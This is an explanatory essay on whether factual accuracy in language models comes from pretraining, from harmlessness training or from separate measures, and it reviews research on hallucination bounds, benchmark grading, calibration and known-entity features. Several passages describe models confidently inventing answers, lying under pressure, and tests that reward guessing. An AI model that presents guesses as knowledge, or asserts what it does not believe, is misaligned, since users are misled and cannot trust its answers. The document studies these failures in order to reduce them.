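# Whether factual accuracy in generative models must be engineered separately from harmlessness

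## What do accuracy, honesty and harmlessness mean, and where in training could each come from?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many of their answers about medicine, law, history and cooking are right, but they may also give a false date, cite an article that doesn't exist, or recommend a dangerous amount of a medicine. They may also give accurate instructions for injuring someone. Developers work hard to train models not to give dangerous help, a goal they call harmlessness. Accuracy might result from that training, come earlier from the text a model learns from, or need separate measures. It is hard to decide between these possibilities partly because several of the terms involved sound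 similar but mean different things.

### Truth, belief and sources

Factual accuracy is how often a model's statements about the world are true. Researchers measure it by comparing each statement with the world, or with a reference work that stands in for it, regardless of how the model produced the statement. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls the ideal case truthfulness, meaning that a system says S only if S is true. Honesty means that the system says S only if it believes S. A fully truthful system is almost certainly honest too, but an honest system can be wrong about many things.

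*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. The model is inaccurate if that belief is false, and it lies if it asserts something else in order to mislead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in much the same way, but cautions that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses as true. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a standard partly for this reason. They also argued that a system rewarded for a false statement could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government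 use, GPT-5 scored highest on factuality and lowest on honesty, which shows that the two diverge in practice.

Faithfulness is agreement between an output and the source it is meant to report. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document in the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful. Some tasks require faithfulness even to a source that is wrong. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that a program that extracts symptoms from a clinical note should keep what the patient reported even where it conflicts with medical knowledge. The difference between faithfulness and truth matters for any assistant that answers from web pages, because a faithful answer from an inaccurate page is false.

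A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model can be well calibrated and still know very little, as long as its confidence is low where its knowledge is poor. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) treats this kind of self-assessment as a prerequisite for honesty, since a model has to recognize what it knows before it can report it.

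Researchers use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. It usually means a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark (a standard test) from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argues for a narrower definition, output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in its prompt. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo in 2021. By late 2024 that was false, because Paris had since held the Games, but it matched the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. This definition helps engineers find the cause of an error. It is less useful to people reading the answer, who can't see the training data and only want to know where the Olympics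 were.

### Harm, refusal and abstention

Harmlessness means not helping with, encouraging or causing harm. Read literally, that rules out any falsehood that harms somebody, but the data developers collect to train for harmlessness can be much narrower. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked paid workers to provoke a model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn the workers picked the more harmful of two possible replies, which they could do without checking any facts.

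Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish two reasons a model may decline a request. Safety refusal is declining because an answer could do harm, such as instructions for building a bomb, even though the model may well be able to give one. Epistemic abstention is declining because the model lacks a sound basis for an answer, as when it is asked for the birthday of an obscure chemist. That basis may be missing because the evidence is absent, the problem has no solution, or the question rests on a false premise.

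Published work does not always distinguish refusal from abstention. Bang and colleagues named their test about invented animals, shops and similar things "NonExistentRefusal", although the behaviour they hope to see is abstention. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats safety refusals as one kind of abstention, alongside responses to ambiguous questions and gaps in knowledge. A high rate of declined questions may therefore reflect a strict safety policy or admissions of ignorance, and it is worth checking which. Admitting ignorance avoids false statements but adds no knowledge. The two behaviours are also not fully independent inside a model, since Lim and colleagues found that suppressing abstention weakened refusal.

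### Four answers to everyday questions

Suppose someone asks an assistant which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and it answers Paris. The answer is true and harmless.

Suppose someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A correct list protects most people who want one, but it also helps someone who means to poison a neighbour. The same true answer can therefore be harmful or not, depending on who is asking. Askell and Carlsmith discuss this question in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published statement of how its Claude models should behave, as a case where preventing harm and assisting it are hard to tell apart.

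The assistant with the old training data gives July and August 2021 as the dates of the most recent Games. This answer is false but unlikely to cause more than trivial harm.

Finally, a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and the assistant names an amount that is far too large. This answer is both false and harmful. The case is awkward for anyone who hopes that harmlessness training will also make models accurate, because the question is innocent and a model that has learned to spot dangerous requests will not flag it. If the model refused anyway, the parent would still need an answer.

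OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, puts wrong medication dosages and dangerous requests under separate headings. It classes wrong dosages as "execution errors", which models should reduce by avoiding factual and reasoning mistakes, expressing uncertainty, and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. It classes requests for self-harm instructions or help with violence as "harmful instructions", which may call for refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can. When OpenAI announced an update of the document, it likewise listed factual accuracy among basic standards of competence and dealt with harm in a chapter on staying in bounds. The way one company organises its rules doesn't settle what happens in training, where a single set of examples might improve both accuracy and harmlessness.

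### How developers build an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a vast collection of web pages, books and code through a neural network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever piece of text comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text. The network learns many facts because much of what people write is true, but the training rewards it for matching the text whether or not the text is true. Pretraining also does little to discourage harmful output, unless the developer has filtered the collection beforehand.

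All later training is called post-training, and it often begins with supervised fine-tuning. Human writers or a stronger model supply example requests with good replies, and the developer trains the base model to predict those replies. This teaches it to answer a question, where a base model might have continued with more questions. What else it learns depends on the examples, which can contain well-checked facts, polite refusals, admissions of ignorance, or none of these.

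Preference training follows, commonly in one of two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model, called the preference or reward model, to predict which reply they would choose. This model then scores the assistant's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons without a separate scoring model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

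A grading model can replace the human judges in either method. The signal is still a preference, and it carries information about truth only to the extent that the judge can recognise false answers and marks them down.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correctness directly, without a judge. The model tries a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes code that has to pass a set of tests, and a program gives the reward if the result is right. No such program exists for most claims about people, places and medicines, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends beyond mathematics and code. Outsiders can sometimes follow a model through these training stages. Zahraei and colleagues did so for two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, comparing versions from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

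The developer then builds a product around the finished model. The product may use retrieval, in which a search tool finds documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to answer from. It may also use filters, often smaller models, to block dangerous requests and replies. Both can change what the user sees without changing the model's parameters.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

Many descriptions of what an assistant should be go back to a 2021 paper from Anthropic by Askell and colleagues. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* proposed that a general-purpose text assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and tested simple techniques for achieving this, such as prompting. Honesty, as the paper describes it, starts with giving accurate information. The assistant should also be calibrated and honest about itself, including its abilities and the limits of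 its knowledge. Askell and colleagues thought developers might train parts of honesty without human input, for example by using search to improve accuracy.

The next year, when Anthropic used the formula in preference training, it mostly left out honesty. Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, but none for honesty, explaining in a footnote that techniques other than pure human feedback might work better for it. Workers on the helpfulness task were told to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply, which brought in some concern for truth, but the harmlessness task asked only about harm. Bai and colleagues expected their method to combine well with systems that answer from search results, but they thought those systems mainly improved the faithful reporting of evidence and that honest self-description would take more work.

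In Anthropic's current wording, Askell and Carlsmith define truthfulness mainly by belief, so Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. They list calibration separately. The model that names Tokyo can be entirely honest by this standard, though it falls short of the 2021 one. A developer who reports progress on honesty may therefore mean either more true statements or fewer insincere ones, and a model can become more sincere without becoming more accurate.

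### What "engineered separately" could mean

A developer could give accuracy its own training objective, with a reward that rises when claims are true and falls when they are false, regardless of what a judge likes. For example, one approach Evans and colleagues suggested is reinforcement learning in which people rate the truth of each statement.

A weaker form of separate engineering is to keep the training method the same and add examples chosen for accuracy, such as curated texts or questions where the right reply is "I don't know". Bai and colleagues provide a precedent for combining separate data under a shared objective. Their preference models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality, but a model trained on a mixture learned both. This result does not rule out adding accuracy to the mixture, provided somebody can label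 it.

Accuracy could also depend on a component outside the model, such as a search engine or a program that checks claims before the user reads them. Only this option can supply facts from after training without retraining the model.

A developer could also test accuracy separately. The test doesn't change the model, but without it, people can mistake other improvements for gains in accuracy, or gains in accuracy for something else. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, so a model that only knows more appears more honest.

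Whether accuracy must be engineered separately depends on what "separately" means, because a system might need a separate test and a search engine but no special training objective. The evidence has to distinguish between three candidate answers.

One view is that accuracy comes from pretraining. On this view, falsehoods are mainly gaps in learning, which larger models trained on more and better text will close. Accuracy should then rise steadily with scale, and later training should matter little. The view has a limit, because some facts were never in the text. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the pretraining data held the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither. Better recall can only help where the data held the correct fact.

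Another possibility is that accuracy comes from harmlessness training. False answers can hurt people, as the overdose shows, so a model that learns to avoid harm might also learn to avoid falsehoods. If so, training on dangerous and offensive requests alone should make a model more accurate on ordinary questions about history or medicine, including those where a mistake would hurt nobody.

The remaining candidate is that accuracy needs measures of its own, in one or more of the four senses. If so, error rates should fall when developers add search, checking and rewards for truth, and stay high when they rely on scale and harmlessness training alone. Pretraining could still contribute to accuracy, since a model that had learned no facts would produce very little that a checker could approve.

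## How much accuracy does pretraining give, and why does it leave errors?

A base model learns facts because facts help it predict text. If the training text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "Florence" after "Dante was born in". After enough sentences like this, the model completes the phrase correctly and can often answer a question about Dante's birthplace too. The parameters that hold this fact also hold grammar, spelling and millions of other facts, and every new training sentence changes them a little. Whether the model retains a fact depends largely on how often the text repeats it.

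### Common facts and rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how repetition in training data affects accuracy on quiz questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

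People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents in the training data. They trained a smaller model, deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents.

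Larger models did better on rare facts, but each gain required multiplying the model's size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to answer rare questions well. They didn't expect more text to help much either, because independently assembled datasets mostly neglected the same facts.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but rare facts are still a weakness. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

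quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Size and topic together account for about 60% of the variation in scores. Because σ is S-shaped, gains are largest in the middle of the range and shrink near the top, so extra size does little for a topic that a model already handles well.

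The largest model of known size in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. According to the formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic. This is a rough extrapolation from one kind of fact, and the number of publications is only a proxy for what was in the training text, which outsiders can't see.

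Smith and colleagues suggest that interference causes the errors. A network has to store more facts than it has independent places to put them, so the stored facts overlap, and retrieving one also picks up noise from the others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the noise. The data fit this account but don't rule out other explanations.

A model can get better at predicting text without learning more facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a small Llama model made 100 training passes over the same documents. Its predictions of those documents improved and then levelled off, while its recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The models in the study learned rare names barely or not at all at any point.

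### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Rarity explains which facts a model is likely to miss, but not why it gives a wrong answer instead of none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers a mathematical explanation. It shows that pretraining would produce a model that makes errors even if every statement in the training text were true.

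Their argument compares generating statements with judging them. All the plausible statements a model might produce fall into either a set V of valid statements or a set E of errors. The judging task is to say which items in a test are valid. Half of the items are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E.

A language model can take this test without any further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the item counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it generates text has a lower limit that depends on how badly it does on this test:

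err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up their probabilities, once according to the model and once according to the training text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

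The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. One is to accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test.

The model may also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. True statements account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors. Vempala says more simply in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, that a model that can't tell valid statements from invalid ones will hallucinate.

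The limit is weak if |V|/|E| or δ is large. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ should also be small after pretraining. If a model gave its high-probability statements too much probability in total, scaling them all down would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model towards such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 agree with this. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

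Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They contrast birthdays with country capitals, which appear so often in training text that models rarely get them wrong.

### Birthdays that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words that rarely appear in its training text. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so if it never appears in the training text, the model can only guess. Predicting how often a base model will have to guess requires knowing how much is missing from that text.

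Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%. A large number of one-off sightings suggests that many species remain unseen.

Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to language models in a 2024 paper. As *Innovation* (2026) summarises their result, a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate at which new facts would be missing from its training text. The 2025 paper extends this to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

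err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has.

For example, if training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions, drawn in the same way, would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text at all. A guess for one of them is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the base model should err on about 20% of birthday questions. The two correction terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. More data would shrink the larger correction towards zero and raise that minimum to about 19.5%.

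The number of people who appear once helps estimate how many others never appear, but the people who appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The 20% figure also assumes that users ask about people roughly as often as the text mentions them, so users will see fewer errors if they ask mainly about celebrities and more if they ask about their neighbours.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, with an error rate of about the singleton rate. According to the 2026 version, follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

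### What the theorem assumes, and what critics say

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. It is also poorly calibrated to the training text, so δ is large and the limit no longer implies that it must make errors. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their example of a model that doesn't hallucinate is a program that uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the limit if the model remains calibrated to that text.

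The singleton result covers only what a model can work out from its training text, so it doesn't apply to a model that can look up a birthday. It also assumes that facts are random and unrelated, and that each can be written in only one way. In practice, one fact in the text often helps a model guess another, such as a person's first language from their birthplace.

Some errors have other causes. Publications usually appear in several places, such as an author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few of them to be singletons. Yet models are known for inventing references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database built from the same text. Counting letters poses a similar problem. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each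 time. Counting is hard because the model receives the word in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

In *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post criticizing the paper, Abbott objects that none of this needs a special explanation. Developers train language models to produce fluent text, and nothing in that training labels statements as true or false. He compares a model to a 3D printer, which can make very detailed objects but has no way to check whether they are fit for a purpose. He sees little sense in rewarding models for expressing uncertainty as a fix, because they were never meant to know things.

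Abbott is right about the objective, and the theorem is consistent with his point. But the theorem also explains something his account doesn't, which is why the same training makes models reliable on capital cities but not on obscure birthdays. It also gives a minimum error rate that researchers can test. Abbott's doubts about the remedy are even weaker, because developers continue training after pretraining, and these later stages can reward things other than fluency. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucinations to zero.

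OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions can't be answered, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A finished assistant may still guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers grade models.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Real training text contains many errors, so the rates in the theorem are probably too low for real models. Repetition helps a model learn both true and false claims.

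In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The larger models they tested generally did worse than the smaller ones, probably because a model that matches human writing more closely also reproduces more of people's mistakes.

Popular myths cause errors for a different reason than rare facts do. An obscure scholar's birthday may be correct in the one place it appears, and a larger model is more likely to retain it. But many texts may repeat a popular myth, and greater capacity alone doesn't make a model more likely to output the truth instead. Smith and colleagues found in 2026 that larger models did better on real publications, but that doesn't show that larger base models are now less likely to repeat myths.

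However, today's assistants also undergo post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If a large assistant does better than its predecessors on questions like those in TruthfulQA, some of the improvement may come from post-training rather than scale.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

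A model may get a question wrong because it never learned the answer, or because it learned the answer but failed to produce it. An ordinary test doesn't distinguish between the two. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

Each model saw the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had to continue it or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. The test for whether a fact counted as known was harder, because the model had to answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, one direction would be asking where Oasis played their first gig, and the other would be asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

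The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. The gap looks larger because one success is enough to count a fact as stored, while a single failure is enough to count it as not known. Still, it is hard to attribute most of these mistakes to missing information.

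Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Some errors that earlier researchers attributed to missing knowledge may therefore have been failures of recall. This is consistent with the singleton result, because facts on even a little-read Wikipedia page are better documented than a birthday mentioned in a single obituary.

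Scale mainly helped models store facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. As the models got larger, a growing share of their errors came from facts they had stored but couldn't recall.

Letting a model "think", meaning write intermediate text before answering, improved recall. In models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and far fewer of those that weren't stored. The strongest models still failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts. Asking in the reverse direction made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't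 produce.

Rephrasing a question made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons that Calderon and colleagues ran. The surrounding conversation can matter much more, as Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) found in *Knowledge After Collapse*, which tested mostly small models. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then had a simulated user insist on a false answer until the model accepted it. Across three models, replacing the user's standard contradiction with alternative messages reduced acceptance of the false answer by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

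Dutta and colleagues then asked the original question again. With the whole argument still in the conversation, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. When they replaced the argument with a neutral acknowledgement, the model could still answer correctly in 42 of the same 46. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no statistically reliable difference between the two conditions. The study looked only at answers, not at how the models store facts.

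## Why do finished assistants guess instead of saying they do not know?

Developers can post-train a model on example replies that admit ignorance. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google did this for its Gemma 2 models and credited the examples with improving factuality. Yet finished assistants still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked where the user had seen the letters.

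### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. Even random guesses at strangers' birthdays add a few points over thousands of questions.

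The preprint illustrates this with two imaginary models that have the same knowledge. Model A indicates whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher on any test graded this way.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of science, mathematics, programming and other skills, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. An invented answer may therefore still score higher than "I don't know".

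Developers use test scores to choose between training data, model designs and training methods. A change that makes a model guess less often can lower its score and look like a step backwards. OpenAI's small reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, both released in 2025, show how misleading the score can be. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, once as written and once with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure.

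| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had a higher accuracy score than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. The two models therefore had about the same factual knowledge, and GPT-5-mini made fewer errors mainly because it abstained more often.

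The argument shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how strong that incentive is. Kalai and colleagues didn't compare models trained under different grading rules. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, so a developer can resist the incentive. In their blog post, Kalai and colleagues say that tests encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations.

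### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The grader picks a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces the expression to p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Most tests now have no penalty, which corresponds to t = 0.

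Penalties like this are an old idea. Some Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues add that developers should apply the penalties to the tests they already care about, instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination, and should state the penalty in each question, as exam instructions do. If the penalty is hidden, a higher one favours models that guess less often. If the question states it, one model can adapt to both high and low penalties.

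In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the change would affect a simple safeguard. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, and also improved the other two models' scores.

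The models still guessed too often when told the penalty, although they abstained more as the threshold rose. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Users also rarely say how confident an assistant should be before it answers, so the assistant has to work out that a mistake about an acronym matters less than a mistake about how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use.

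### Confidence after post-training

A model can only follow such a rule if its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Post-training can weaken that connection, as it did for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measures confidence as the probability the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. Yet the same post-training had little effect on GPT-4's exam results and greatly improved its answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

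Later researchers have tried to find out which training stage makes calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with direct preference optimisation was not.

The paper attributes this guessing to the training objectives. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper loss, which a model minimises by giving each possible output its true probability, whereas direct preference optimisation uses a loss without this property.

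Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also make models overconfident, even though it rewards correct answers. Researchers often measure the problem with the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), every model tested on mathematics problems had a calibration error above 0.3 (30 percentage points), and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse.

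Models don't seem to have to lose calibration to give better answers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changed the training method to take the model's uncertainty into account. Two Qwen mathematics models trained this way kept their calibration and were at least as accurate as models trained in the usual way.

Much of the lost calibration can also be restored after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of base models to correct that of finished ones. Correcting GPT-4o with a small Gemma model reduced its calibration error from about 21% to 7%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tested on medical questions after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the error fell from 25% to 5%.

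Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and finished versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using three methods of estimating confidence. Whatever the model's size, the finished versions were better calibrated on all three and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison covered only one model family, and the outcome probably depends on the training recipe and on how researchers measure confidence.

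The conversational format may also contribute to guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident in their own answers and give the same answer a lower confidence rating when the user supplies it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) connects these findings with the argument about grading. Training improves what developers measure, and they generally measure accuracy rather than calibration.

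### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that controls whether the model answers a question or declines. The researchers found a group of internal features (patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts) that makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. These features are active by default. When a question mentions something well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the default ones, so the model answers. When the question mentions an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines.

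The researchers then activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. Similar errors can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name switches off the default, and the model produces something plausible. This helps explain why a half-known name can be riskier than an unknown one. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

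Ferrando and colleagues had already found a similar mechanism in smaller open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then searched the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that split this activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

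Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known items, such as "Michael Jordan" or the film "12 Angry Men", and others almost only for unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan" or the invented film "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the finished version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" direction, and much less often when they removed that direction from its parameters. Strengthening the "known" direction had only a slight effect overall, but it made the model invent facts about a fictional player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

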